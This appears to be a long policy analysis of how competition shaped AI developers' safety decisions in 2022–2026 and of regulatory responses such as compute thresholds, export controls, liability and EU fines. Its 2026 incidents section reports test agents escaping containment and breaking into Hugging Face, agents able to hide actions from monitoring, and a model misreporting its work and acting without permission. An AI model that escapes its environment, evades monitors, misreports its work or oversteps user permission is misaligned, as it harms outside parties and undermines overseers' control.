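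The number of developers matters much more when a single open-weight release would make a dangerous capability permanently available. Going from five developers to 12 doubles the chance of a mistaken release if their errors are independent. As cheaper methods spread, the number of developers able to build the capability can grow this much without any new company reaching the frontier. Common tests could make each developer less likely to err, but they could also give all of them the same blind spot. Making the least careful developer more careful would help most.

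## What developers did when speed and caution conflicted

Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, AI companies have rushed out products, weakened written safety promises, paused training and, in one case, abandoned a model shortly before its launch. The race models predict the rushed products and weakened promises. But a company can also rush because it wants revenue, or drop a rule because the rule was badly written, so attributing a decision to competition requires evidence that the company would have acted differently without rivals.

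Four kinds of evidence can help show whether competition led a developer to put speed before caution. A company may say that competition was its reason, though it could be using its rivals as an excuse. A decision may come just after a rival's move, but frontier developers release models so often that this can easily be a coincidence. If four rivals each launch a major model every three months at random times, there is a 46% chance that at least one did so in any given fortnight. Internal documents are better evidence because they weren't written for the public, but outsiders rarely see them. It also helps to compare a decision with what the same company did when it faced less competition, although its models will have changed too.

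### Safety rules that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

Under OpenAI's framework, models at the "High" danger level need adequate safeguards before release, and models at the "Critical" level also need them during development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that if a rival released a dangerous system with weaker protection, "we may adjust our requirements". The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective, presumably than the rival's.

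One reasonable argument for this clause is that strict limits on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if attackers can already get what they want from a careless rival's model. But every developer can use the same argument. If five developers relax their rules in turn and each raises the total risk by 10%, which may look small, the total risk rises by 61%. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Its internal safety advisory group makes recommendations, and its leaders make the final decision.

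Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. OpenAI said it would handle that risk by limiting political uses of its products and investigating misuse.

The stated reason for the clause is competition, and the clause concerns what a rival might do in future. It is good evidence that OpenAI expected race pressure, but not that this pressure had already changed a release.

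Anthropic's original policy, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, said that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its promises to delay a model depend on its rivals.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
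|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| All competitors at this level have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
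| Competitors are close and at least one lacks strong measures | No specific promise to delay |

The last row follows from what the policy leaves out, and it describes the same situation as the race models. Even when Anthropic is ahead, the promise to delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The first two promises also cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

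Anthropic still has safety plans that it expects to carry out whatever others do. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it to. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the appendix on competitors.

Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

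Some of Anthropic's other reasons for the new policy had less to do with rivals. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2026) said its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It also expected a single company to be unable to provide some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". A promise to pause until it had such security might have meant stopping indefinitely.

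Anthropic named competition as a cause of loosening its policy, and the policy was stricter when competition was less intense. But Anthropic also had far more revenue to lose from a pause in 2026 than in 2023, which would be a reason not to pause even without rivals. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rejects competition as an excuse. He argues in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the companies helped create the race by resisting binding regulation for years.

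### The July 2026 safety grades

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known comparison of developers' safety practices. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4) | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade in winter 2025 |
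|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four received lower grades in the later one and only Meta received a higher one. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels.

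The grades depend heavily on the judgement of a small group. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers were already worried about advanced AI. Four companies, including all three with failing grades, did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information about them. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

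The grades also don't show why a company's practices are weak. According to the reviewers, Mistral's leaders play down the risks of frontier AI, so its low grade could have a cause other than race pressure. The grades are more useful for identifying which developers take the least care. DeepSeek and Mistral have the lowest scores, and both publish model weights, which makes their mistakes harder to undo.

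### Products rushed out after ChatGPT

The launches that followed ChatGPT are the clearest case of competitive pressure. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had let the public try it only in limited demonstrations. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal Google presentation about accepting a different level of risk when releasing AI products.

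Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. Google's promotional material for Bard contained an error about a space telescope. Bing's chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations about ten days after the launch.

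All four kinds of evidence support the same conclusion in this case. Nadella spoke openly about the rivalry, the launches came a day apart, a reported internal document discussed risk, and Google had been more cautious before ChatGPT. The known harm was fairly small, and both companies could correct their products because they ran the models on their own servers.

### Shorter testing and the GPT-4o update

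The evidence from 2025 is weaker. When OpenAI updated its framework that April, The Decoder noted recent reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that testers were getting days instead of months, and its unnamed sources blamed competition.

OpenAI explained the faster testing differently, saying that reasoning methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. If automation made every test ten times faster, nine days would be enough for work that used to take three months. But automation helps less when people need time to explore a model and discover dangers that nobody has written a test for. The comparison with GPT-4 and the unnamed sources make race pressure plausible, but no published internal document confirms it.

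Later that April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, sometimes endorsing harmful ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said that some testers had felt something was wrong with the model's behaviour, but that it released the update anyway because its other tests looked good and users in a trial liked it.

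OpenAI wanted to please its users, and it gave their immediate approval more weight than the testers' doubts. None of the four kinds of evidence suggests that a rival influenced OpenAI in this case, and it could have made the same mistake without any competitors.

### Restricted access to Mythos and Astra

In 2026 developers began to hold back some of their most capable models. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese state control. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as writing that the wait, from February to June, had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month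 model lead".

Anthropic's four months without a general release are evidence against the view that developers always release as soon as they can. The wait was probably expensive, because new models bring in most of the company's revenue. But Anthropic believed it was well ahead of its competitors, which is when waiting is least risky. No outsider has confirmed Amodei's estimate of the cost, which he gave in October, shortly before the company published its prospectus. A developer can also use a model for its own research while limiting its release.

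OpenAI slowed parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra after concluding on 7 August that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. OpenAI still planned to release the model, and on 3 September it began doing so, starting with selected organisations. It restricted the model's most powerful cyber abilities to a smaller group.

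OpenAI's safety framework seems to have made a practical difference. The company said it imposed its strictest security controls on Astra because of the Critical threshold, and it added monitoring whenever the model used tools. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its rules if a rival is careless, but it also gave the company a reason to accept delays, and it slowed the release without preventing it.

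### The Hugging Face incident and the training pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that they also broke into four other services that OpenAI did not name.

The 2022 prediction was about developers deploying models despite possible harm, but this model harmed Hugging Face during testing, before any release. Building larger models can therefore harm outsiders before a company has decided whether to release them.

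Like OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta contained their models poorly during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from all three. The break-ins by Google's models happened in May, but the company disclosed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Without the companies' internal schedules, nobody can tell whether competition left them less time to make their tests secure.

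OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then gradually restored these activities. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold at the time.

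OpenAI reported that these measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. If the computing power for that activity is fixed, monitoring now takes about one sixth of it. In terms of the simple contest between firms, OpenAI moved part of its budget from speed to safety. It gave the incident and Astra's capabilities as its reasons, and did not wait for its competitors to do the same.

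Anthropic did not announce a similar pause at first. It claimed that its guardrails prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some of its own work after its models took unauthorised actions. By then it had resumed most of that work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had built systems to detect and stop dangerous behaviour.

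The public learned about much of Anthropic's pause after it was over. This matters because, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, a pause can encourage rivals to slow down only if they know about it.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that, during the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of its research environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

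OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier AI training more than three weeks earlier. On 22 October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

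### A shelved model and a delayed one

During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model completed difficult tasks better than its predecessors but was less honest about what it had done and more often went ahead without asking the user's permission. Researchers inside the company had raised these concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

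OpenAI's decision is the strongest case of caution in 2026 because the company gave up a more capable model weeks or even days from launch. Competition would have been a reason to release it, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold it back, since an unreliable agent can damage a customer's files or systems. The company was under political pressure too, because AI executives were to meet President Trump the next day.

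The cost was probably modest. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and by November it had built a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Meta also reported delaying a model, Muse, over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg announced this while implying that the whole industry did not need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as able to manage the risk by itself. Too few details are public to tell what Meta lost by delaying, or whether its competitors influenced the delay.

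In late November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of some new models. Anthropic planned to wait 14 days before using each newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. This wait is unusual because, unlike a delayed launch, it limits the company's own use of a model.

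Anthropic delayed training its next AI model by six weeks. Amodei said the delay was not a response to a particular incident and was significant given the competition between American developers. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Smaller-scale research would continue. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay in January if he was not satisfied with progress.

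Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because outsiders didn't know the original date and won't see training begin. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. But the blog notes that Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying training of a new model by more than a month. A false statement there could have had legal consequences, so the delay is probably real. The disclosure also means that Anthropic decided on the delay before the listing, when bad news could still have lowered the price of its shares.

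The decision is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier argument, summarised by Fudan University, that a developer pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety goals. A short delay sets a developer back less than an open-ended pause, and OpenAI had recently held back a model, which may have made waiting feel safer. Public pressure after the summer's incidents could have had the same effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) justifies slowing down without stopping on the grounds that AI's risks depend on how people build it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimistic view without really arguing for it.

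### How much the delays changed

The best-documented delays of 2026 were short, and the companies kept other work going.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months | Access for selected organisations |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training and tests |
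| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, in September | 11 days | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Development of later models |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and sales |

At the usual rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a six-week delay would set a developer back about 1.6 points and a four-month delay about 4.7, if all progress stops during the delay. The six-week delay would be hard to detect in the scores, which are uncertain by several points. It could still be long enough to fix a known security fault, but it gives researchers little time for problems they don't yet know how to solve.

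The public record probably makes developers look more careful than they are, because a company has more reason to announce a pause than to disclose that it cut a test short. But some caution may also go unreported, such as when a developer drops a dangerous model early in training.

The 2022 prediction was right that developers would have strong motives to release large models despite possible harm. OpenAI released Astra within a month of deciding that the model might have reached the company's highest danger level for cyber capabilities. But the leading developers restricted access, delayed training or gave up a particular version more often than the prediction suggested. They lost money and time by doing so while their rivals were still competing, so competitive pressure did not always determine their decisions.

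The evidence that race pressure influenced developers is strongest for the launches after ChatGPT and the changes to Anthropic's written promises. Race pressure may have shortened OpenAI's testing in 2025, but it doesn't explain the GPT-4o mistake. In 2026 it seems to have shortened developers' delays more than it stopped them from delaying, though their own financial commitments would have had the same effect.

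The two companies with the most detailed record of pauses, Anthropic and OpenAI, also had the highest safety grades. Their restraint is weak evidence of what DeepSeek, Mistral or xAI would do with an equally dangerous model. Even Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves when to stop, what work to exempt and when it was safe to resume.

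## Laws and public spending that could change the incentives

Anthropic and OpenAI held back models in 2026 mostly under rules they had written themselves and could relax. Governments can influence these decisions by limiting who can train a large model, paying for other people to study or build one, making a harmful release more expensive for the developer, or requiring the developer to learn and disclose more about a model before releasing it. By late 2026, lawmakers in Europe and America had done much more about testing and disclosure than about who pays for the harm.

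### The five proposals of 2022

Ganguli and colleagues wanted governments to give universities cheap or free computing power. They argued that this was affordable by the standards of other sciences, since the Large Hadron Collider had cost $5 billion to build, while a model like GPT-3 cost between $1 million and $10 million to train. They cited a planned American facility, the National AI Research Resource, and BigScience, a research collaboration using a French supercomputer. BigScience released BLOOM, an open-weight model slightly larger than GPT-3, in July 2022, and the American facility began as a pilot in January 2024. But the price comparison no longer holds for anyone who wants to match the leading developers. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, more than seven times as much as the collider, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

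They also called for more "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave before customers get it. Developers and governments have adopted this proposal more fully than the others. EU law now requires such testing for the most capable models, outside groups have examined OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI has used AI agents to attack its own research environments. But testing has also created dangers, as when agents taking part in a test broke into Hugging Face.

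The governance proposal was that companies try new structures, such as directors who represent civil society, and that governments turn voluntary good practice into standards and laws. Anthropic later set up a trust that elects most of its directors. Safety frameworks took that path from voluntary practice to law, and California now requires large developers to publish one. But the companies had weakened some of their promises by the time other states followed.

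Progress on evaluation tools was less complete. Ganguli and colleagues particularly wanted tools that search for new capabilities, because fixed tests measure only known ones. Researchers have built many tests since, but most are still fixed. The last proposal was to study sudden jumps in capability and look for warning signs. Later research traced some of the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but nobody has found a reliable warning sign for abilities that no one has thought to test.

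None of the five proposals would make a developer pay for damage to other people.

### Compute thresholds and licences

Under *Article 51* of the European Commission's text of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore carries systemic risk. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the developer must then test the model (including by red teaming), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its equipment from cyberattack. An open-source licence does not exempt the developer from these duties.

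A threshold like this determines who has extra duties, but it doesn't stop anybody from training a model. American lawmakers have mostly chosen a higher figure, often combined with a revenue test.

| Law or bill | Developers it covers | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those with general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force, with fines possible since August |
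| California's SB 53 | Those above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Published safety framework, incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Utah's HB 286 | Those above 10^26 FLOP, with the heaviest duties at $500 million in revenue or more | Published safety plan, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Died in the state senate |
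| FRONTIER Act, US House | Those above 10^26 FLOP | Risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports | Under revision |

The Utah bill failed after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Critics often argue that such rules entrench large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over more revenue. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate but 4% of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said in a December debate that inconsistent state rules could be especially hard on smaller businesses and drive some services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

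The thresholds answer much of this objection for rules on frontier models. At the 2025 price calculated earlier, 10^26 FLOP costs about $130 million in chip time, so few small businesses will reach that threshold soon. Lawmakers can also make duties increase with size, as the FRONTIER Act would, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The objection is stronger for companies just above a threshold and for those that adapt other developers' models, which EU rules can also cover.

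A more serious weakness is that compute is an imperfect measure of danger. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, he argued that a smaller specialised model could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A compute threshold can also miss the more capable of two models. DeepSeek-V3 outscored GPT-4, but its estimated training compute is a third of the EU threshold, while GPT-4's is about twice the threshold.

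Regulators therefore have to balance covering dangerous models against keeping their own workload manageable. Training methods improve at least threefold a year, so a threshold meant to keep catching the same capability would have to fall by that much every year. But the number of models above any fixed threshold is already rising fast, and Kumar and Manning warned that governments that underestimate this growth may lack the staff to enforce their own rules. A threshold that rose with the leading models would keep the workload steadier, but it would stop covering models with a dangerous capability once the leaders had moved on, just as more developers were acquiring it.

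The EU tries to deal with this by treating the threshold as a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that its model poses none, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission must also change the threshold when technical progress requires it. As of July 2026, the text still gave the original figure.

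None of the measures in the table requires a developer to hold a licence. A licensing law would go further than they do, because developers would need permission before training or releasing a model. Licensing would help most if the authority could identify the least careful developer and refuse it a licence. It would also give established companies a reason to lobby for conditions that newcomers can't meet.

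### Chip exports

The United States requires licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. This reduces the computing power that developers there can buy, which should limit how many of them can train frontier models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since stopped sending its H200 chips to China.

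With one of these approvals, an export official could give another developer enough chips to match the computation used in the largest known training run. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100. If Tencent's 150,000 chips were all that fast, running them for 100 days at 40% of peak speed would provide about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as that run used.

Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, until the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November. A week later it restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and to six other companies in South East Asia. Members of Congress want to go further with the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The Act's supporters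 were trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

It is hard to tell how well the controls have worked, because Chinese companies have had much less money as well as much less compute than the American leaders. Their models have still been only roughly four to ten months behind the leaders'. This suggests that controls are better at limiting the number of developers at the very top than at keeping a capability from spreading.

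Export controls may also encourage China to make its own chips, and may increase hostility between the two countries' developers. In one version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, cutting the number of teams from five to four would not improve safety if hostility rose by a quarter. Supporters can reply that sites using Huawei's chips still have far less computing power than the largest American data centres, so the controls do delay Chinese developers. Whether that delay makes anyone safer depends on how developers and governments use it.

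### Mergers and limits on resources

Governments could reduce the pressure to race by allowing developers to merge, or slow the race by limiting all developers' computing power. But in the race model from Chicago and Vanderbilt, such limits can make firms less safe when few firms are competing.

For example, two firms might each have 100 units of computing power and believe they need to use 60 for speed to stay in the race, which leaves 40 for safety. If a government cuts each firm to 80 units and neither dares to devote less to speed, each has only 20 left for safety, half as much as before, and the race is no slower.

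Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists who built the model, suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. UChicago Harris quotes her as saying that they would then "have room to pursue both safety and new capability". The government would then be giving public money to companies it had protected from competition. It could require them to spend the money on safety, but it would need to check that they did. A narrower option is to cap only the compute used for training and leave safety testing unlimited, but companies would then have a reason to describe ordinary research as safety work.

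Competition authorities are also poorly placed to apply such a policy. They normally ask whether a merger would raise prices or reduce choice, and either effect is a good reason to block a merger between two frontier developers. They have no established method for weighing those harms against a lower risk of catastrophe.

### Public computing and public projects

Public research computers let people who don't work for a developer train models or examine existing ones. Britain's Isambard-AI, for example, has 5,448 chips, each with roughly the computing power of an H100. At 40% of peak speed, the whole machine would take about 53 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI had about 320 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. A machine of this size is useful for studying open-weight models and testing safety methods, but its users can't study how a frontier model develops during training unless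 a company gives them access.

Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that giving more people access to large amounts of compute could add to the risk, because more developers would have to coordinate. They thought the increase would be small, since the number of commercial developers was already growing and academics have much less reason to sell what they build. This argument is good for models offered as products but weaker for open-weight models, because academics gain from publishing their work, as BigScience did with BLOOM.

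Public computers are limited in size, which keeps this risk low for general language models. Biological models are more worrying, since AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. The operators of public computers can refuse dangerous projects, but they need enough expertise to recognise them.

A government could also build frontier models itself. UChicago Harris reports that in the Chicago and Vanderbilt model, a public project that puts safety ahead of speed can provide a safer route to powerful AI and make private competitors more cautious. The simple contest described earlier suggests that the project's effect depends largely on whether it replaces a private developer or joins the existing ones.

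With two private firms, each puts 33% of its budget into speed, and the risk of disaster is 33%. If a public project replaces one of them and commits to spending only 10% on speed, the other firm's best response is to cut its share to 23%, and the overall risk falls to 19%. If the project instead joins both firms as a third competitor, each firm raises its share to 36%. The risk then hardly changes, falling from 33.3% to 32.8%, because the project's caution only just makes up for the extra competition. This contest is much simpler than the Chicago and Vanderbilt model, but it gives a government that wants to slow a race a reason to take over existing capacity rather than add a competitor.

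The project would also have to be good enough for private firms to treat it as a competitor. UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland as a country pursuing a similar project. In September 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about one eightieth of the compute used for Grok 4. A model of that size can serve researchers and public services, but it gives OpenAI no reason to slow down. To compete, a government would have to spend on the scale of OpenAI's $50 billion compute bill for 2026. It would also gain a great deal of power over citizens and other countries, and unlike a company, it would have to give up some control to let an independent regulator handle enforcement.

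### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it occurs, so it directly raises the share of the harm the developer bears. In the earlier worked example, a share of 40% was enough to make release unprofitable.

The law is slowly moving towards holding AI developers liable for harm. A revised EU directive extends product liability to software, including AI, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product don't have to prove that its maker was negligent, but they still have to show that the defect caused the damage. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or the losses of businesses, so it would do little for a company whose systems an AI agent had broken into. California's SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer over catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. The state later passed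 SB 53, which focuses on disclosure instead.

Lawmakers can make a developer responsible only for misuse that it could have foreseen and prevented. This addresses developers' objection that they can't control what strangers do with a model, especially one with open weights. The EU's new ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, works roughly this way. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a developer breaks the law by selling a system intended for this purpose, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks adequate safeguards. A system's ability to make the images isn't enough on its own. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes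 amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. It is an attempt to make developers answer for harm to people who are often not their customers.

Liability fails when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. Compulsory insurance could partly solve this. In the earlier case of a 1% chance of $500 billion in damage, the developer could pay at most $50 billion, so its expected bill was only $0.5 billion of the $5 billion in expected harm. If the law made it insure a further $150 billion, a premium equal to the insurer's expected cost would add $1.5 billion, bringing the total to $2 billion. That is 40% of the expected harm, just enough to remove the profit in the worked example. If better safeguards halved the chance of disaster, and the insurer could verify this, the total would fall to $1 billion, so the developer would have a reason to spend up to $1 billion on those safeguards.

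Insurers would need a good estimate of that 1%, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes to base it on. A single fault could also cause losses for many customers at once. A scheme like the one for American nuclear reactors could partly address these problems. Reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident at any plant costs more than that insurance covers, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. An AI fund would have few contributors because there are only about five frontier developers, so the government would probably have to cover the largest losses, which would subsidise the risk unless it charged for that protection.

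### Fines and access to the European market

A fine can punish a developer for skipping a test or hiding an incident before anyone is hurt. The European Commission's powers to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a larger company with steady revenue, the maximum is

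0.03 × 365 ≈ 11 days of revenue

The maximum fine can be a much smaller share of a fast-growing company's current revenue, because the Commission uses the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, so the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $138 million. Anthropic earned about $184 million a day in the third quarter, which equals the maximum fine in about 18 hours.

The fine needs to be compared with what a company gains by releasing a model early. Suppose early release raises its revenue by 10% until the date a compliant release would have happened, and the company keeps 85% of the increase after the cost of serving customers. Each day of early release then earns it 8.5% of a day's revenue. The table shows how many days of early release it would take to earn as much as the expected fine.

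| Chance of receiving the maximum fine | Company with steady revenue | Anthropic, fined on its 2025 revenue | Anthropic, fined on its 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 129 days | 9 days | 96 days |
| 25% | 32 days | 2 days | 24 days |
| 10% | 13 days | 1 day | 10 days |

The last column assumes that Anthropic earns as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. If a new model added 30% to revenue instead of 10%, all the figures would be a third as large.

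So the maximum fine could deter a company from skipping a few weeks of tests, but only if the company expects the Commission to catch it and fine it close to the maximum. The Commission must show that the breach was intentional or negligent, hear the company's defence, and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take into account promises the company made under the EU's voluntary code of practice, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. American penalties are much smaller. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter.

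Losing access to the European market could cost a company more than the maximum fine. Assuming Europe provides 20% of its revenue, each day of exclusion would cost it 17% of a day's worldwide revenue after deducting serving costs. For a company with steady revenue, the total loss would exceed the maximum fine after 64 days. For Anthropic, it would exceed the maximum fine on its 2025 revenue after just over four days.

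The Commission has only indirect power over market access. *Article 93* allows it to "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer ignores the request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101, with the same 3% limit. A large company would probably comply anyway, since its business customers would not want to rely on a model that regulators wanted withdrawn. For an open-weight model, withdrawal would only stop new downloads from the developer.

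Strict rules might also drive AI work abroad, but a company that trains a model outside Europe must still follow the AI Act to sell it there. Arab48 reports that the Commission questioned Chinese companies, among others. However, Kumar and Manning noted that the EU wouldn't regulate models available only elsewhere, and that its rules could make companies less willing to release models in Europe. If a company withheld a model, Europeans would lose its benefits but still be exposed to some of its harm, such as cyberattacks from abroad. Europe's rules work best when its market is worth more to a developer than the cost of complying.

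### Testing, audits and disclosure

Most of the new law aims to improve what people know before and after a release. An outside audit could be valuable even if it misses many faults. In the earlier example of five developers that each had an independent 5% chance of a mistaken release, an auditor that caught 60% of the mistakes would cut the chance of at least one such release from 23% to 10%. The benefit would be smaller if every auditor used the same tests.

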